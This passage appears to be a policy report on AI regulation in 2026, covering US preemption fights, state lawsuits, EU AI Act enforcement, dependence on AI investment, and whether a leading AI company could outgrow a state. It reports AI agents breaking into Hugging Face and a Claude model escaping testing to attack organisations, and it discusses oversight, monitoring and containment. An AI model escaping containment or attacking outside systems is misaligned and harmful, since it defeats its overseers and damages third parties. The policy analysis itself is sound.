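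The draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, while keeping state laws on subjects such as child safety. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never have set its own standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. Hashim did find some parts of the draft better than FRONTIER, including the provisions on company security and on AI models that escape containment.

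Anthropic's experience helps explain the draft. In June the Commerce Department had taken two of the company's models off the market with one letter and no hearing, which gave it good reason to want a judge involved. But the draft also included weak audits and a ban on state action, neither of which would have protected Anthropic from arbitrary federal orders.

A month before the leak, Carney (2026) argued from the right in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big companies have no need to capture AI rules because the rules originate with them. Anthropic's draft looks like an attempt to originate such rules, but it went badly. Within days, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. None of the three bills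 in December followed Anthropic's approach to state laws.

### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

States can also act against AI companies without passing new laws. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people considering suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

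California separately sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No injuries were reported, so the loss of control alone might not have been a reportable incident under SB 53's narrowed definition. A lawsuit still lets the state demand internal documents and seek a remedy, but only after the damage has happened.

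Preemption's effect on such suits would depend on its wording. The original FRONTIER Act would not have preempted generally applicable laws, so states could have kept suing companies for misleading the public. Under Anthropic's draft, a state might still have won damages over an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but its courts could not have suspended the model on the ground that it might cause a catastrophe.

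## How the European Union's AI Act was written, weakened and enforced

The European Union's AI Act applies in all 27 member states, so a company that wants weaker rules can concentrate its lobbying on Brussels and a few large capitals. Companies and several governments fought the Act's rules for general-purpose models while legislators were negotiating them, and again while experts were writing the detailed guidance. The rules survived in reduced form. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them.

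### The fight over foundation models in 2023

The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, and had no separate rules for the underlying models. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the developers of every "foundation model", then the common term for a general-purpose model. The member states' governments also had to agree, and by October negotiators were close to a compromise with stricter duties for the most powerful models.

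On 10 November French, German and Italian officials rejected any binding rules for foundation models, and the talks broke down. About a week later the three governments circulated a joint paper, which Reuters obtained. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and argued that the law should govern uses of AI because the risks lay in how it was used, not in the technology. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December.

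| | Parliament's text (June 2023) | Joint paper (November 2023) | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must manage risks | Developers of all foundation models | Nobody by law; companies follow codes of conduct | Developers of models with "systemic risk" |
| Documents | Technical documents and an entry in an EU database | "Model cards" describing each model | Technical documents and a public summary of training data |
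| Testing | With independent experts | Left to the codes | Evaluation by the developer, including simulated attacks |
| Fines | Yes | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three governments did not get their main demand, because the final duties are binding and carry fines. But they helped limit the heaviest duties to fewer companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This is a tenth of California's threshold, but in December 2023 probably only a few models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, had passed it. Smaller developers have since begun to train larger models too, so the concession now helps them less.

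### Mistral and its adviser

The French developer Mistral was well below the threshold at the time. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded it in April 2023, with Cédric O as an adviser and shareholder. O had been France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. In June 2023 he helped launch an open letter in which more than 150 executives criticised the Parliament's text, and he later warned that the law could kill Mistral.

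France's ethics authority had told O not to lobby his former colleagues in government until 2025. In September 2023, however, the prime minister appointed him and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to a committee advising the government on generative AI, which let O give ministers his views at their invitation. The magazine *Capital* reported that his consulting firm had paid €176 for Mistral shares that were worth about €23 million by that December.

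This revolving-door case is more troubling than most because O's former government adopted the position his company wanted within months. But no public document shows that he changed anyone's mind. President Macron had his own reasons for protecting a French AI company, and he publicly criticised the final deal, warning that Europe would regulate things it no longer invented. Germany had its own developer to protect, Aleph Alpha. Italy had no comparable company and still signed the paper, so worries about competitiveness went beyond Mistral.

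In February 2024, a few weeks after the member states approved the deal, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Some members of the Parliament felt misled, since France had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative to the American companies.

OpenAI's threat to leave the EU achieved less than an appeal to national pride did. In May 2023 Sam Altman said the company might stop operating there if it could not comply with the law. He withdrew the remark within days, and the European Parliament adopted its stricter text in June.

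### What changed in the Code of Practice

The Act describes developers' duties only in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in the details. Following the Code gives a company a straightforward way to show that it complies with the Act, but companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must prove compliance some other way.

Drafting of the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI began in autumn 2024, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. The model developers also had separate workshops with the experts writing the code. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, called this privileged access. The experts needed to know how developers test their models, but the developers could use the same meetings to argue for lighter duties.

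The first draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, in November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Several members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that companies could now treat risks to fundamental rights and democracy as optional. The final version, published in July 2025, kept the list of four but added an instruction for companies to look for other risks.

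The companies lost on some points. The final Code requires outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, with some exceptions, such as a model that closely resembles one already shown to be safe. California's legislators dropped outside audits from SB 53 two months later. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that signatories must also assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and may "only proceed" with developing or using it if they find the risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

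Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Microsoft also signed, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but on 19 November the Commission proposed pausing part of the law. The proposal was in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026.

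The Omnibus postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

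The postponement is weaker evidence of frontier AI developers' power than it might seem, because it did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models. Developers' duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026. Employers, banks and manufacturers that use AI gained most from the postponement, along with the firms that sell them software.

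Governments were also unprepared, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would be the point of contact for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025. Without a delay, companies in much of the EU would have faced rules that no authority was ready to explain or enforce.

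### Companies, Washington and Europe's own doubts

Lobbying documents show fairly clearly what the companies wanted. *TIME* used freedom-of-information requests to obtain a 2022 paper in which OpenAI argued to EU officials that GPT-3, then its main model, was not high-risk in itself. The final Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. This is consistent with successful lobbying, but many officials already preferred to regulate uses of AI, as the Commission's first draft had done. The 2025 letter asking the EU to pause the Act came mostly from companies that buy AI, so it reflects the wishes of European industry more than those of the frontier AI developers.

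American officials pressed the EU openly. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI. That spring, Bloomberg reported, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. The Commission published the Code anyway. In August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The *Financial Times* reported in November, citing a senior EU official, that Brussels had discussed changes to the AI Act with his administration. Those talks may have influenced the Omnibus, though American officials had complained most about rules that the Omnibus left in place.

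The best-documented cause is Europe's fear of falling behind. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, criticised the burden of EU technology rules in a report on competitiveness that the Commission had asked him to write. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk stage of the AI Act, and two months after that the Commission proposed something very close to it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times, drawing on more than 20 interviews, similarly concluded that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

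The case for capture is therefore weak by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Officials had their own reason to delay, and they kept the rules that the frontier developers most disliked. Years of industry warnings may have caused some of the fear behind the delay, but the available documents don't show which beliefs officials formed on their own and which they took from companies.

### What the Commission can do, and what a fine would cost

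On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents from model developers, evaluate their models and fine them. Its AI Office does this work. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall" a model (European Commission).

Lawyers disagree about how strong this last power is. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its strongest tool is a fine. The law's wording partly supports him, since the Commission "may request" a withdrawal. But the Commission can fine a company just for ignoring the request, so the power to remove a model is about as strong as the threat of that fine.

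The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, and 3% of that is $1.5 billion.

However, the law bases fines on turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, so a fine imposed in December 2026 could not exceed roughly $390 million. A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 turnover and could be much larger. In either case, the maximum equals about eleven days of that year's revenue. A company might rather pay it than withdraw its best model from Europe for several months.

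In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, using a law that makes disobedience a crime. The European Commission has to work more slowly, because before fining a company it must send its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic would have welcomed such a procedure in June, but the procedure also gives a company time to keep selling a dangerous model.

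### An office with about 40 safety staff

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). By late September, the New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 people, well under half the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

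The AI Office can commission independent experts to evaluate a model, and a panel of 60 scientists advises it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders in which civil society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The whistleblower channel may prove more valuable than a few extra staff, because an employee can reveal that a declaration is false when an outside evaluator would not know where to look.

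Before August, the office depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In May, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the Commission examine a new model, while Anthropic had not done so for Mythos. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission would make sure it got any access it needed once its new powers began. The office still had trouble getting access in late July. Since August, a developer that refuses access for an evaluation has risked a fine, so this is one area where the law clearly improved the Commission's position.

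The office used its powers quickly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Checking the companies' answers is much harder than asking for documents, and a small unit could spend months reading the replies.

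### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the office its first serious cases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that Europe had learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog".

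Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests to leading developers covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

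On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether research testing is exempt

OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible legal defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which could matter because Hugging Face's computers were real systems outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and that definition fits an unplanned escape poorly.

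The Commission could argue instead that the models were already legally on the market, even if nobody could buy them. The Act's preamble treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo thinks this can include a system that only the developer's own staff use. The Act's exemption for scientific research covers only models built and used solely for science, so in his view it would not protect a model that a company uses to develop its next product.

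The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* takes the opposite view, advising that the Act generally does not cover purely internal use unless the model is essential to supplying a product or service, or affects people's rights. The first exception brings the two views closer, because a model that writes much of a developer's code could well be essential to its products. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty.

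The facts of the Hugging Face attack complicate both arguments. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The Next Web reports that the company's flagship model, Sol, also took part, although MLex describes the models as unreleased. If Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, the exemption would be a poor defence, because a developer must manage the risks of a marketed model throughout its life. The internal model is the harder case, and such models matter most if companies increasingly use AI to build better AI.

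People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. This approach looks more promising than arguing that an accidental escape was a market launch. But OpenAI could still object that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission had the power to fine it, though its duties under the Act had applied for almost a year.

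The Commission could avoid that objection by focusing on what the companies have done since August. It can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its requests, even if the original test was exempt. This case would be narrower than one about AI agents escaping, but about 40 people could probably manage it. As of early December the Commission had opened no formal investigation, and there was no public sign that it had asked either company to change or withdraw a model.

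## Governments' dependence on AI investment

European officials delayed part of the AI Act because they feared falling behind in AI, while officials in the United States worry about losing investment that is already under way. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" for the company's data centres (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). Such a guarantee would lower OpenAI's interest costs, but taxpayers would owe the money if the company could not pay.

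Friar took the remark back within hours. According to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, she wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI". In a post quoted by ITPro, he said that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. Unnamed officials confirmed that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

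### What OpenAI asked for in writing

Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked the White House science office to work with Congress on extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI servers and electrical grid parts (Lehane, 2025). He also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers of scarce supplies such as transformers and processed copper. He did not ask for a guarantee of OpenAI's own debts, so Friar's correction was accurate on that point.

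The tax credit could still have been worth more to OpenAI than a guarantee. It covers 35% of a project's cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $500 billion on data centres. If all of that had qualified, the credit would have been worth $175 billion, shared among the sites' owners.

Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected that these requests were part of a plan. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, she wrote that OpenAI appeared to be entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have "no choice but to step in". In January she accused the company of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public bear its losses (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Such a plan is hard to prove, because a company that expected huge demand would also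 borrow and build as fast as it could.

### The support that followed

A year later the government had not guaranteed OpenAI's debts, but it had helped the industry in less visible ways. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) list several in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. In August the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted some data centre debt from important rules, which makes the debt easier to package and sell to investors. On 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The following week the Senate passed a large bill that would speed up permits for energy projects and data centres.

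Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call this a covert bailout, a term they take from the law professor Cheryl Block. An overt bailout gives a failing company cash or credit, while a covert one supports it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. The term fits the exemption for data centre debt fairly well, because the exemption helps companies borrow when lenders might otherwise hesitate. It fits the permitting bill less well, because faster permits would also help many companies that have nothing to do with AI and would not save a developer that had run out of customers.

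### Why officials hesitate without being lobbied

Suppose a finance minister considers a law that would halt the largest AI training projects for a year. Builders would cancel data centres, chip orders would fall, and investors would sell shares in the companies that make and use the chips. Many pension funds hold those shares in proportion to their market value, so people who never chose to invest in AI would lose part of their savings and spend less. The industry has structural power because the minister can foresee these effects without being lobbied.

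September 2026 was an unusual test of governments' dependence on AI investment, because some of the companies were asking for restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman agreed that "pacing" would be worth the cost. AI-related shares slipped on the next trading day. President Trump refused to add guardrails and wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Two weeks later he said he would "never stifle" the technology, then announced that he and the industry's leaders had signed a voluntary accord on reviewing it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026).

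Trump could hardly have been doing what Amodei and Altman had lobbied for, so the episode is better evidence of structural power than most. However, he also cited competition with China and had disliked AI regulation for years. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg had also played down the danger, and Huang sat to Trump's right at lunch on the day of the accord.

This kind of power protects the industry's spending better than it protects any one company. The same administration took Anthropic's best models off the market in June, and construction continued. Sacks's remark about replacing a failed developer implies the same. A government that wants the boom to continue can still punish a single company, as long as investors don't expect it to punish the rest.

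### How much growth comes from AI

OpenAI's letter cited an internal analysis estimating that the first $1 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP over three years. Early figures made such claims look plausible. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without data centres and information technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). In March 2026 an article in the IMF's magazine also attributed a large share of American growth to AI investment (IMF, 2026).

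These figures overstate how much the economy depends on AI, because they are calculated by subtracting the investment and holding everything else constant. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports do not add to American GDP. The boom also raises interest rates, which holds back house-building and other investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, allowed for both effects by simulating the economy with the Federal Reserve's model. He found that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year. Together with the accompanying rise in share prices, it had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

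By then the largest technology companies had spent more than the $1 trillion in OpenAI's forecast, though not all of it in the United States. The forecast period has not ended, but the gain so far is a small fraction of 5%.

Furman expects a collapse to do about as much harm as the boom did good, only faster. That would hurt a president's party at an election, but it would be milder than the recession after the 2008 crisis, when American GDP fell by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%. He stresses that his estimate comes from one model. A rougher method gives a similar answer for the effect of a fall in share prices. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, assumes that households cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar they lose on shares. A $10 trillion fall would therefore reduce spending by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP.

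### The borrowing behind the boom

Governments could become more dependent on AI investment, because the companies' spending plans run for years. By Bloomberg's count in late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including some leases that last 30 years. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that American data centres and their equipment will require an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share of the economy than the country's railway or motorway booms took.

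The five companies' capital spending will probably pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. They are filling the gap with bonds, leases and joint ventures, which spread the risk to banks, insurers and investment funds. Separate companies set up to own the data centres owe much of this debt, so it may not appear in the technology companies' accounts, even when the technology companies have promised to cover losses.

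On 26 November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular partly because companies in the industry invest in their own customers, which then buy from them. The Bank estimated that the big cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, and that their debts and other commitments exceeded $4 trillion. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the industry, including chip makers and data centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government.

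Defaults on this debt could cause damage that a simulation of lower spending and share prices would not include. The Bank also warned that the industry's demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world, and that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to a shock. Finance ministries that cannot afford a rescue have more reason to avoid causing a crash.

### Why a $2 trillion company is not as rich as a state

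Anthropic's shares were about 45% above their offer price on 4 December, valuing the company at roughly $2.2 trillion. OpenAI's funding round in March valued it at about $850 billion. The companies' revenue is not on the scale of a small state's, although their valuations can give that impression when compared with the $5.2 trillion that the US government collected in the 2025 fiscal year.

| | Amount | Time the US government takes to collect as much |
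|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the five technology companies, 2026 | More than $800 billion | About eight weeks |
| Anthropic's share offering, November 2026 | $81 billion | Less than six days |
| OpenAI's revenue, yearly rate in November 2026 | About $50 billion | Three and a half days |
| Anthropic's revenue, yearly rate in April 2026 | More than $30 billion | About two days |

Anthropic's revenue has grown since April, but even if it has tripled, the company takes in less in a year than the government does in a week. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

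A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. That value belongs to the shareholders and exists only on paper. The company can raise cash by selling new shares, but a very large sale would push the price down, especially if investors knew that the company needed the money to fight its own government. The price also depends on investors expecting the company to be free to sell its products. The Commerce Department's letter in June took away that freedom for two of Anthropic's models in one evening, and a longer ban would have lowered the share price.

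A high share price is still useful in politics. A company can use its shares to buy competitors and to pay researchers far more than a government can, and its founders can sell some of theirs to fund a super PAC. Such uses could help a company to capture a state, but not to defy that state's courts and police.

### What happened to the banks after 2008

The American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September 2008. The next day, it rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan, because officials feared that a second collapse would bring down much of the financial system. Within weeks, Congress authorised up to $700 billion for further rescues. Promises that officials make in calm times, like the one Sacks made in 2025, are therefore a poor guide to what they will do in a panic.

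Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, sees no parallel between banks and technology companies, since failure is normal in Silicon Valley. The two do differ greatly in how a closure would affect their customers. Employers could not have paid their staff if the big banks had closed in 2008, whereas most of OpenAI's customers could move to another developer if it closed, and someone would buy the data centres cheaply. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, reports that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

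But the government also rescued General Motors, which was not a bank and which other carmakers could have replaced. It feared job losses at the company and its suppliers. A rescue in AI might likewise target the lenders and builders around a developer rather than the developer itself.

Rescued companies lost some of their independence. The US government pushed out General Motors' chief executive and took about 60% of its shares, and Britain took most of the shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made large American banks hold more capital and pass yearly stress tests. But in 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed five years later.

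### Government stakes in AI companies

AI companies might come under state ownership even without a crash. In August 2025, the Trump administration took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in return for grants, most of which Intel had already been promised. The following summer, news reports said that OpenAI had offered the government a stake in the company. Anthropic had held no such talks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). When *TIME* asked Trump about taking stakes in both companies, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." In the same interview, he threatened penalties over AI agents that go rogue, according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

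A stake in an AI company could give officials votes and information, but also a reason to be lenient. If the government owned 5% of a company worth $850 billion and a strict safety rule cut the share price by a tenth, its stake would lose about $4 billion in value. This may be why OpenAI made its offer, though it might also have hoped to avoid harsher treatment.

So far, governments' dependence on AI investment has done more to protect the industry than to bring it under public control. Officials have eased rules on debt and permits without asking for ownership in return. When they did take control of model releases in June, they were worried about cyberattacks, not the economy.

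### Falling shares and unwanted data centres

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 tested how officials would react to a smaller shock. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, and chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. Investors worried about borrowing costs, the returns on AI spending, and the chance that the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction.

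The White House called for limits on liability a week after the Nasdaq's drop, and later that month Trump again warned against stifling the AI industry (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)). Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer think the fall in shares sped up the administration's favours to the industry. The liability proposal may fit that account, but Trump had made the same promise in September, before the worst of the losses. In Congress, legislators published stricter AI bills while prices were falling, so any fear of hurting the market did not stop them.

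Opposition to a rescue was also growing. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats on 20 November to rule out public money under any circumstances. Two of the group's staff, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), had argued in August in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that refusing a bailout could win the party a lasting majority. Such a pledge might make lenders more careful now, but it would be hard to keep if pension funds and banks were failing.

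Companies have less power over the places where they want to build data centres. A threat to invest elsewhere works only on people who want the investment, and voters rejected data centres in almost every local ballot on them in November. These voters would have to live beside the buildings and might pay more for electricity, while much of the investment would go to chip makers abroad. The Senate's permitting bill is meant to speed up construction, but the House had not voted on it by late November, and the Democrats take over Congress in January.

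## Whether a company with a large lead in AI could overpower a state

No AI company could resist the US government by force today, and even Anthropic takes in less money in a year than the government collects in a week. But some researchers think one company could become stronger than a state within months if its models began improving much faster than everyone else's. Nothing like this has happened, so the evidence consists of forecasts, simple calculations and history.

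### From self-defence to a single supplier

Ajeya Cotra, who researches the risks of advanced AI, makes the argument on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She starts by saying that governments will need AI to protect people from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that AI commits at great speed, and police may need it to stop killings by intelligent drones.

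This is already happening in cybersecurity. Anthropic announced its flaw-finding model Mythos in April 2026. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That was more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Developers will struggle to fix so many flaws in time without AI.

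According to Cotra, the leading AI developers have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If AI models take over AI research and speed it up enormously, those few months could be long enough for the leader to build models far more powerful than any rival's. Human institutions and weaker AI might be unable to defend against them.

If the company then sold its models, the police and the army would come to rely on it alone, and Americans might have to "rely entirely on Claude" for protection from Claude. A model trained to obey the company's chief executive would give that person hidden control over the whole government. If the company instead kept its best model to itself, it might develop weapons that threatened the US military.

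In both cases the company would have outgrown the state. A state that depends on one supplier can usually wait until a second is ready, but here the second might never catch up. Cotra also worries about AI models that develop goals of their own, but this argument holds even if the models do exactly what their makers trained them to do.

### How three months could become two and a half years

If one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival when its models become good enough to do AI research by themselves, and its research then runs ten times faster, its lead will grow quickly. The rival, still working at the old pace, needs three months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes 3 × 10 = 30 months of progress, measured at today's pace. The rival is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap in progress has grown from three months to two and a half years.

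The result depends heavily on whether the rival also speeds up. If it does, it reaches the leader's starting point sooner, and the leader has less time to extend its lead.

| Rival's research speed, compared with today | Time it needs to reach the leader's starting point | Leader's advantage by then, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 3 months | 30 months |
| 2 times faster | 6 to 7 weeks | 15 months |
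| 5 times faster | 18 days | 6 months |
| 10 times faster | 9 days | 3 months |

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view in which any lead could only widen after AI automates research, so that even a small one becomes unbeatable. That would require the leader's research to keep accelerating. If it instead holds steady at ten times today's pace, the gap stops growing once the rival reaches the same pace.

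Rivals can speed up by using the leader's published models for their own research, training on those models' answers, or hiring the leader's staff. The leader can prevent some of this by keeping its best model secret, which is why the secretive version of Cotra's scenario produces the larger gap.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how AI discoveries spill over between two countries. The numbers in its main example come from a scenario and are not estimates. The country that starts six months behind gets about 81% of its early progress from the leader's discoveries. It needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, or 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months, but takes about 15 of those months to get halfway. A rival following the same path six months later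 would be less than halfway when the leader finished.

The tenfold speed-up in the example is possible but unlikely, on Davidson and Houlden's (2025) estimate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they put the chance of more than ten years of progress within one year at about 20%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea that automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*.

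*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) expects automation to speed up AI research at least somewhat, but warns that a shortage of computing power or the practical difficulty of fitting AI into research could limit the gain. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. A company three months ahead would therefore finish roughly one new model before its rival caught up. To gain 30 months of progress in that time, it would have to make one enormous jump, shorten the training, or find ways to improve the models it already had.

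### Why leads have been short so far

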